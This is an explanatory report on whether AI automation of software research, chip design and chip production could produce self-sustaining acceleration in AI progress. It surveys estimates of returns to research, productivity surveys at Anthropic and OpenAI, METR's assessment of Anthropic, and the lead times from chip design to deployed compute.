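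Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, put the threshold for an explosion in the economy as a whole at 13 per cent of tasks automated in every sector. Automating 8 per cent in every sector would double the rate of steady growth, so AI could double economic growth without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. A system only just above the threshold can still take many decades to reach explosive growth.

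### Economic feedback as a third route

Compute can also grow through economic feedback, in which AI revenue pays for more chips. Ordinary investment doesn't lead to explosive growth, because each additional machine adds less when the number of workers stays the same. But if AI can do the workers' tasks, buying chips adds workers as well as machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023) find in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models. Automating research alone might not transform the economy.

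The calibrated condition gives a rough idea of how much this route could contribute. The weights on software and hardware add up to 6. A common threshold of 13 per cent implies that all the weights add up to about 7.7, which leaves about 1.7 for the rest of the economy. Suppose AI does 60 per cent of software research and no chip research. This supplies 0.6 of the required total of 1, and the other sectors would supply the remaining 0.4 if AI took over about a quarter of their tasks. Compute and AI capability would then both grow ever faster, even though AI did no chip research.

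Economic feedback can also improve chips. AI revenue could fund thousands of additional human chip engineers, and performance per chip would then rise faster than its old trend, even though AI had supplied only the money. To switch off economic feedback in a model, the analyst has to hold spending on both chips and chip research at the level it would have reached without AI revenue. To switch off hardware feedback, the analyst leaves spending alone and removes AI's work on chip design and production.

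### Whether software alone would be enough

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the case for a software-only explosion in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They hold hardware constant and assume AI has taken over all software research. Whether progress speeds up then depends on the returns to research, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

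The mechanism is the same as in Solomonoff's doublings, with software in place of computing speed. In Eth and Davidson's toy example, each doubling of efficiency requires 50 per cent more research than the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes three-quarters as long. If the first doubling takes two months, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. This corresponds to an r of about 1.7.

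Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, 1.1 for linear programming, 3.5 for satisfiability solvers and 0.8 for chess programs. Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4.

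In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden start from the figure for image recognition and adjust it in stages:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run add further gains | 4 |
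| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for algorithms suited to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation, assumed around 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimated range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. The final estimate is close to the starting one only because two large upward adjustments and three large downward ones nearly cancel. The first adjustment doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. If we use 1.7 and keep the other adjustment factors unchanged, the final estimate falls from 1.2 to 1.0, and the acceleration disappears.

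The accompanying forecast depends less on this than it appears to. Forethought gives a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent for more than ten years. Much of that compression comes from a one-off jump in the pace of software research when AI takes it over. In the simulation, this jump ranges from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8. Software is assumed to supply half of recent progress, so software research at eight times its usual pace would deliver four years of ordinary progress in one year, even if it did not accelerate further. At the median values, each doubling initially takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before.

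Software can also improve very quickly for a year even when its feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. In an example from Forethought's earlier paper, software takes a month to double just after full automation and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Seeing three years of progress in one year would therefore be strong evidence that research effort had jumped, but only weak evidence that the software loop could sustain itself.

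A newer estimate, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two kinds of progress that r combines: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute delivers on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone eventually leave huge numbers of AI researchers waiting for humans to do the remaining tasks, while capability gains alone spread the same compute over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

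In Tadepalli's calibration, capability has returns of 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22), comfortably above the threshold, while efficiency has returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), close to it. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the simulated cases. It occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve more of the uncertainty than learning everything else in the model.

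Tadepalli and Forethought disagree about whether many weaker researchers can replace a better one. Forethought treats a gain in capability as equivalent to some number of extra copies, so fast capability progress can make up for slow efficiency progress. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Without that equivalence, the large capability returns can't make up for the low efficiency returns. Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so the 49 per cent figure depends on the assumption that compute for training and experiments isn't a bottleneck.

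### Whether chips would make the difference

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives odds for all three loops, assuming that AI has fully automated the work in question and that no regulation or other human decision slows it down.

| Loop | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | |
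| Chip technology | About 65% | About 75% |
| Chip production | About 80% | About 90% |

The estimate for chip technology starts from historical returns of about 5. It falls to about 3 because human thinking is only part of what goes into hardware research. It then roughly doubles because better chips also allow more capable models, and falls again to about 4 because the easiest improvements are running out. Chip production scores highest because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots' design pushes the returns above 1.

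Forethought adds the loops' returns together, as in the calibrated condition. Two loops with returns of 0.7 and 0.6 would each fade alone but accelerate together.

On these odds, software alone is enough in 50 cases out of 100. Adding chip technology raises the total to 75, so in 25 cases better chips sustain an acceleration that would fade with software alone. Adding chip production makes the difference in another 15. Forethought's judgements therefore imply a 40 per cent chance that acceleration would be possible only with some form of hardware feedback.

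These estimates also imply that software and chip technology would often each be enough alone. Their separate chances of 50 and 65 per cent add up to 115, but the combined chance is only 75, so both must be enough alone in at least 40 cases out of 100. In those cases, removing either loop leaves the other running, so the but-for test gives both zero credit. The same test gave a total of 200 per cent in the first example. When either loop would be enough, it is more informative to ask how much slower the acceleration would be without each one.

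Forethought calls its note rough, and the odds are judgements about an economy nobody has observed. They are more useful for showing how the loops relate than for their exact values.

### Borrowed returns, physical limits and bottlenecks

The returns in all of these models come from research that people did under other conditions. Davidson and colleagues take their hardware figures from the history of Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. Transistor density isn't the same as a chip's AI performance, and the chip industry's future returns may differ from its past ones. The case with 60 per cent software and 10 per cent hardware automation is explosive only if hardware's weight is above 4. If the weight were 2, the sum would be 0.8, and AI would have to automate half of hardware research to reach the threshold through hardware alone.

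Two points reduce this worry without removing it. Forethought cites returns of about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, measured by the cost of computing instead of transistor density, though it warns that the figure may be too high. Returns on hardware could also fall a long way and still exceed 1. Software has no such margin, since the estimates for chess programs and satisfiability solvers lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and the answer can therefore depend on the choice of field. The evidence from AI itself is somewhat more favourable, since Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. But those areas improved while compute was growing, and compute would not grow in a software-only explosion.

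Physical limits would eventually end any explosion, and the dispute is over how soon. Forethought assumes that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, compared with an estimated 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. This suggests that AI training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matches human learning. People are probably far from the limit too, because they learn from limited data and their brains evolved under biological constraints. Allowing for both gaps, Forethought puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away, but admits that much of this is guesswork.

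Software progress could stop accelerating long before it reaches its limit. In the simulation, returns decline steadily as software approaches the limit. If they start at 1.2, they fall to 1 after a sixth of the distance. With the limit 11 orders of magnitude away, progress would stop accelerating after a gain of less than a hundredfold, and most of the remaining improvement would come at a slowing pace. Chips have fundamental limits too, and Forethought lowers its confidence in the chip technology loop because experts think the current approach to making chips is nearing them, but it doesn't estimate how much this reduces the returns.

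Tasks that AI can't do are a further obstacle. The calibrated condition assumes that plenty of AI labour on some tasks can make up for slow human work on others. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that many AI workers could instead be held up by tasks that only humans can do, so each additional AI worker would add less and less. If such bottlenecks are strong, the calibrated thresholds are too low.

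The reply is that the bottleneck shrinks as AI learns to do more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of all research tasks, even unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370-fold. Progress can keep accelerating if the share of human-only tasks falls fast enough, and Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy. This reply is weaker if the last tasks are harder to automate than the earlier ones. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow research.

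### Whether millions of AI researchers can work at once

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026, Epoch AI) raises a problem that better estimates of r would not solve. Standard models allow for some duplicated effort. In Forethought's simulation, for example, doubling the number of AI researchers makes software progress only about 23 per cent faster. But every further doubling adds another 23 per cent, so enough researchers could produce any rate of progress.

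Trammell argues that a field can use only so much research effort at any given time. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. AI research has the same problem. More chips allow more training runs but don't make each run shorter, because some calculations in a run must wait for earlier ones. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

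The limit can rise, since faster chips shorten the calculations and better tools help agents divide up the work. Trammell calls such advances parallelization technology and describes what happens at different rates of improvement. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate only once.

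An r below 1 still rules out a software-only explosion in Trammell's model, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that one would happen. The same reasoning applies to chip research, where many of the sequential steps take place in factories, so it weakens the case for both loops.

Trammell also gives reasons for doubting that the limit will bind soon. Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training, so replacing human teams with them could raise the limit a lot at once. AI researchers can also become more intelligent, which speeds up research without adding more of them. Copies of one model currently tend to make the same mistakes, but developers may learn to build AI teams whose members vary more in how they think than people do.

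To measure the limit directly, Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and the same amount of time. The experiment would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat work, and whether better coordination tools increase that size. Fixing the time helps separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over the years. Until someone runs this experiment, the high estimates of r are stronger evidence that software progress could speed up a lot than that it would keep speeding up.

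### How delay affects each loop

A loop can be strong enough to sustain itself and still be slow. Burtsev measures the strength of a loop with a reproduction number, much like the number of people that one infected person goes on to infect:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later AI research. χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing and integration, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. If an improvement could raise research productivity by 3 per cent, two-thirds of that gain reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 1 per cent harder, then R is 2. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

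The formula for R does not include the human effort or money going into research. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling the overall pace of research makes gains feed back twice as fast, but research also gets harder twice as fast, so R is unchanged. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that a loop amplifies itself. A loop only slightly above the threshold can also grow too slowly to be noticed. In one of Burtsev's simulations, feedback never reaches the threshold, yet broadly capable AI still arrives about 2.7 years earlier. In another, the loop crosses the threshold for a while but drops below it again before AI becomes broadly capable.

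The delay, τ (tau), is the time between an improvement in AI and its return as better AI research. However fast the research itself becomes, the growth of the amplified gain can't exceed

ln R ÷ τ

Burtsev does not apply this formula to chips, but we can do so as an illustration. Suppose a software loop and a chip loop both have an R of 2. With a three-month software cycle, the limit is 2.8 a year, so a gain can double four times in a year, or grow 16-fold. With a two-year chip cycle, the limit is 0.35 a year, so a gain takes at least two years to double. The chip loop would need an R of 256 to match the software loop's speed.

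Even a much stronger chip loop would be slow by comparison. With an R of 5 and a two-year cycle, its limit is 0.8 a year. A software loop with a three-month cycle can match that with an R of just over 1.2. Returns on hardware research look higher than returns on software research, so the chip loop could be more likely to sustain an acceleration by itself, but it could still contribute little in the first year.

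Shortening the delay can therefore matter as much as strengthening the loop. Forethought suggests that developers could shorten the software cycle by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish each run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute per run.

The loop can also span several organisations. Burtsev extends the model to organisations that learn from one another. If each of two companies has an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and another 0.5 from the other's, their combined R is 1.2, ignoring delays, although neither could sustain the loop alone. A chip designer and an AI developer could be in the same position, so testing only one of them could miss the feedback between them.

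## Measuring how much AI speeds up software research

Whether the software loop could already sustain an acceleration depends on how much more research a company gets done each time its models improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimated this in September 2026, and their figures imply that the loop has a little more than half the strength it would need. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined Anthropic from the inside and found that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before.

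### The threshold and the estimate

The calculation multiplies three factors, and the loop sustains itself if the result is above 1:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms

The returns to research are the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI on research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues use the 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year. They assume that effort also triples, because staff numbers at leading companies grow two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. The returns are then ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.

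Across past models, three times as much training compute has been associated with a score about 7.1 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points, although the evidence on scale-dependence casts doubt on this assumption.

With returns of 1, research effort has to triple for software to keep its pace while efficiency triples. If staff and chips stay fixed, the 7.1 extra points have to supply that tripling, so each point must add

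ln 3 ÷ 7.1 = 0.15

or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate what a point really adds, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That gives

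ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent per point. At this rate, a threefold gain in efficiency would raise research effort only 1.9-fold, and progress would slow down unless the company added staff or chips. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of about twelvefold over the same 16 points.

### How much the result depends on its inputs

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and say they have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to more capable AI. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of a different model, Opus 4.8, and treats staff productivity as the whole of research effort. If labour has a weight of one-third, roughly the salary share in one estimate of training costs, a fourfold gain for staff raises total effort only 1.6-fold.

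The table changes one input at a time. The last row assumes, for illustration, that running AI on research accounts for a tenth of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year.

| Change | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Staff became 1.4 to 2 times as productive | 15% | 2–4% |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 9% |
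| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Compute for AI researchers grew 100-fold | 20% | 9% |

The loop crosses the threshold only if efficiency grows tenfold, which is the unreliable estimate from the capability index. Even at that rate, the loop stays below the threshold if labour makes up only a third of effort.

The last row has some basis in fact. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of the calculation because they don't know what share of research spending the inference represents. A 100-fold rise could be from 0.05 to 5 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would imply very different changes in the size of the research effort.

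Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent change. If productivity reached 1.5 times its starting level after the first ten points and four times its starting level after the last six, the average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last six points would have added 16 per cent, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing. Their formula for the returns to research is also valid only while efficiency grows at a roughly steady rate, so it becomes less reliable during an acceleration.

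They also describe a way to estimate the gain without asking staff. Data on the trade-off between training and run-time compute imply that one more index point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more compute for running AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running them gives the gain in total effort. If the share were 10 per cent, each point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent. Even using the 30 per cent figure, more than half of research spending would have to go on running AI researchers for the loop to reach the threshold. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. This makes it more likely that the loop was below the threshold, though the trade-off data date from 2023.

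### What workers say

In METR's May 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold figure from Anthropic. The workers had different jobs and probably used different models, so both estimates could be honest. But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a July 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

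The models in that trial are long out of date, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps now, though it is better evidence of how reliable surveys are. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and problematic framing.

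Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research disputes this and guesses that making staff five times as fast would be enough. If progress rises as a power of labour speed, a true fourfold gain would speed up overall progress 1.3-fold on Anthropic's figure and 1.8-fold on Redwood's. Redwood doubts that the fourfold gain is real partly because a 1.8-fold speedup would be a dramatic change.

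### What companies count

Companies' own records don't rely on self-report, but most measure activity rather than research progress. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

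In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90 per cent of the code, not ten times as productive as that share might suggest, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. An engineer who used to write 100 useful lines a day might now merge 100 useful lines and 700 lines of marginal tests and tools. That would be eight times as many lines, but the extra code would have little effect on the next model.

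Anthropic has also reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completes autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This is a better measure of automation than lines of code, although it depends on how the company divides the work into pieces and weights them. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of the work, the remaining three-quarters may still determine how fast research proceeds.

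OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of daily use. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. An agent can run all night without finding anything useful, so running time doesn't measure research progress.

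The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its available compute had grown significantly too. AI may have helped researchers set up more experiments, or they may have run more because they had more chips. An analyst who credits the whole rise to AI would be counting added compute as software feedback.

### Trials and tests on research tasks

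AI now does very well on test problems with a clear score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results where AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. But the models pass few tests of complex debugging, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

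A test may also be easier than the job it imitates. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own employees' work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although those two models have the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. A gain on the index may therefore improve real research less than it improves test results.

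OpenAI's records of real work fall between these findings. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths, but a researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The amount of intervention matters as much as the success rate, because a company with thousands of agents would need many people to supervise them.

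Controlled trials would be the best evidence of a speed-up, but they are becoming harder to run. Programmers who now hand most of their coding to AI may refuse to do half their tasks without it, or may leave out of the trial the tasks where they need it most. The trial would then underestimate the gain. A trial of individual tasks would also miss the effect of a whole research team reorganising around agents.

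### From faster coding to better algorithms

Suppose a researcher spends 40 per cent of the week writing code and AI makes this four times as fast. The same work now takes 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 of a week, so the researcher is 1.4 times as productive. Instant coding would raise this only to 1.7, because the other 60 per cent of the week is spent choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. The effect on overall AI progress is smaller. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and compute grows fivefold, software accounts for about 40 per cent of progress, so making software progress 1.4 times as fast speeds up overall progress by about 17 per cent.

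How much this holds research back depends on whether AI also learns to do the other steps. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 expected AI to progress from programming to doing research on its own. One scientist at a leading company thought a model that is really good at coding is almost already very good at AI research. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies were.

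The evidence since then is mixed. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of its own researchers, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. At OpenAI, high-level planning is still a minimal part of what agents write, though researchers may limit agents' planning for reasons other than ability.

Another obstacle is that agents find the easy improvements first. In July 2026 METR published a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model from Trammell's proposed experiment. Human contributors need about $2,500 of labour for each further 1 per cent of speed. The agents' first gains were cheap, but further gains nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, on a task people had already heavily optimised.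 If other problems follow the same pattern, a hundred times as much spending on agents would produce far less than a hundred times as much progress. But a new model could find improvements that the old one missed, so the limit may rise with each generation.

AI helps most where it can check its own work, as with code that has to run faster without changing its output. Some of these gains are limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already reaches half of a chip's possible speed, so its efficiency can at most double. Steps that AI can't improve impose a similar limit. If half the cost of training comes from a step that AI makes ten times cheaper and half from a step it can't improve, training becomes about 1.8 times cheaper, and improving the first step further could at most make training twice as cheap. Limits like these would produce a spurt of growth that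 looks like the start of an explosion and then fades.

Progress may also stay limited to abilities that are easy to check. This wouldn't necessarily stop the software loop, which needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. But algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI's usefulness for other work grew slowly, and economic feedback would strengthen less than we would expect from test scores.

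### Signs that progress has sped up

If AI is speeding up research a lot, models should be improving faster, and there is now evidence that Anthropic's are. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9.

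The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. All these figures are for well-specified tasks, where AI progress is probably fastest.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably had a larger role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. This is the most direct evidence available against crediting a recent acceleration to hardware by default. But it doesn't rule out some contribution from hardware, since a company can also use more compute to run experiments and agents.

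New techniques can produce an acceleration just as large. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best index score began growing 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers put more emphasis on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). AI agents did little research at that time. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so nearly all of it already includes this faster growth, and the doubling since October 2025 is a further increase. Reasoning models are therefore a weaker explanation for the new acceleration, but another advance of the same kind could have contributed.

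We can check whether METR's figures fit the surveys. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by 72 per cent. If compute is growing at its old rate, all of that must come from software, which supplies between 36 and 59 per cent of progress on the estimates given earlier. Software progress would therefore have to be 2.2 to 3 times as fast as before. That is hard to reconcile with workers' reports that they are at most twice as productive, unless newer models help them much more. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead, software progress would be 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast, which is close to what the workers reported.

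Outsiders can't settle which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The answer matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI doing research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

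Progress could be twice as fast even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that does not show that the loop could continue on its own.

### Which measures are public

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what follows from it. Eight of them bear most directly on the strength of the software loop:

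| Measure | What is public |
|---|---|
| AI's results on research tests | Many results in system cards |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | A few, mainly on programming |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Outside estimates that differ widely |
| Staff surveys of AI use and productivity | Some results from Anthropic |
| How researchers spend their time | OpenAI reports what agents do, not how staff divide their hours |
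| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Outside estimates of total staff |
| Division of compute between activities | Outside estimates, and OpenAI's 100-fold rise without its starting level |
| Compute's share of research spending | Estimates of compute spending at several companies |

The other six mostly concern oversight, such as how often AI-written work contains defects and which actions AI may take without approval. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that companies report measures but haven't said what values would lead them to limit automation.

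Measures that are easy to publish, such as headcount and compute's share of spending, are often hard to interpret. A fall in headcount could mean that AI has replaced researchers, but headcount may rise until automation is nearly complete, because AI makes each remaining human task more valuable. Compute's share of spending rises if AI agents take over work from staff, but also if the company buys a larger training cluster. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. If compute's share rises while researchers spend less time coding and more time checking agents' work, automation is a likely explanation. If it rises but researchers spend their time as they did before, the company has probably just bought more chips.

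## Tracing AI's contribution to chips through to usable computing power

AI's engineering help takes longer to reach hardware than software. A better chip design adds no compute until a factory has made the chips and somebody has plugged them in. The full chain of hardware feedback has six links:

1. AI proposes a change to a chip's design, or does part of the design work.
2. The chip turns out better, or is ready sooner, than it would have been without AI.
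3. A factory makes it in volume.
4. The new chips form a noticeable share of the compute in use.
5. That compute trains or runs better AI.
6. The better AI helps to design or produce a later chip.

Companies usually announce design improvements, often a year or more before the chips add much to anyone's total compute. The gain in total compute can also be much smaller than the gain in the improved circuit, because the circuit is only part of a chip and that chip model is only part of all the AI chips in use.

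### How long each stage takes

Several of the lead times below come from Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI has designed for itself, working with the chip company Broadcom. Tape-out is when engineers send a finished design to the factory.

| Stage | Recent lead times | What AI has helped to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Concept to tape-out | Usually two to three years, about one for Jalapeño | Writing, checking and tuning circuits |
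| Tape-out to first shipments | About ten months for Nvidia's Rubin | Writing software for the new chip |
| Tape-out to large volumes | About two years for Jalapeño | Little public evidence |
| New chip factory | Three to four years | Little public evidence |
| New data centre | Four months to several years | Little public evidence |

The figure for the usual design time comes from HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*. A Chinese industry analysis, 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), gives a shorter range of 18 to 24 months and reports that AI is helping to cut this to under a year.

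A chip that is designed quickly can still reach data centres late. The best source on the stages after tape-out is *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia taped out Rubin in October 2025 and began shipping it around August 2026. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño only a month after Rubin, but most of its planned production falls at the end of 2027.

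Factories take longer. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. The time to set up a data centre varies much more. In 2024, xAI set up its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but it used an existing factory building. Shan and colleagues report that connecting a data centre to the electricity grid repeatedly takes longer than making the hardware or putting up the building. The newer Colossus 2 relies heavily on its own generators because its grid connection is so far behind.

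### What AI does in chip design

Engineers describe a circuit in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. Electronic design automation (EDA) programs turn this code into logic gates, arrange the gates on the chip and help check that the result still works. In a two-year project, writing and verifying the RTL can take 12 to 14 months, according to 虎嗅网. If AI halved that time, the chip would be ready six to seven months sooner, provided nothing else delayed it.

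Chip design suits AI agents because they can change a circuit, run the EDA tools and try again. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, describes engineers starting hundreds of agents to work overnight on verifying designs, making signals arrive in time and saving space on the chip. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* quotes him as saying that this work is much less straightforward than writing ordinary code.

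One difficulty is that feedback is slow. A change that looks good when the tools first convert the code into gates may bring no benefit once they have placed and wired those gates, and finding out can take days. Data is also hard to get, since most real designs stay inside the chip companies. Synopsys, one of the three companies that dominate EDA, is working with OpenAI on a model, GPT-Synopsys, that will learn to operate its tools directly. Adoption can be slow too. 虎嗅网 describes a typical trial in which fewer than ten engineers use an AI design tool for 12 to 18 months before their company decides whether to expand it.

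The last link in the chain requires better general models to also be better at chip work, and there is some evidence that they are. In November 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models on two small open-source processors, both far simpler than an AI chip. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra at speeding up one of them. The models scored higher still when they designed a processor from a written specification, partly because they could leave out features such as performance counters.

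### AlphaChip and the choice of baseline

Google's AlphaChip has the longest record of any AI system in this field. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained it to arrange the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. It places one block at a time and receives a reward at the end for short wires and little crowding. Google reported in *Nature* that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of the company's engineers, who could need months.

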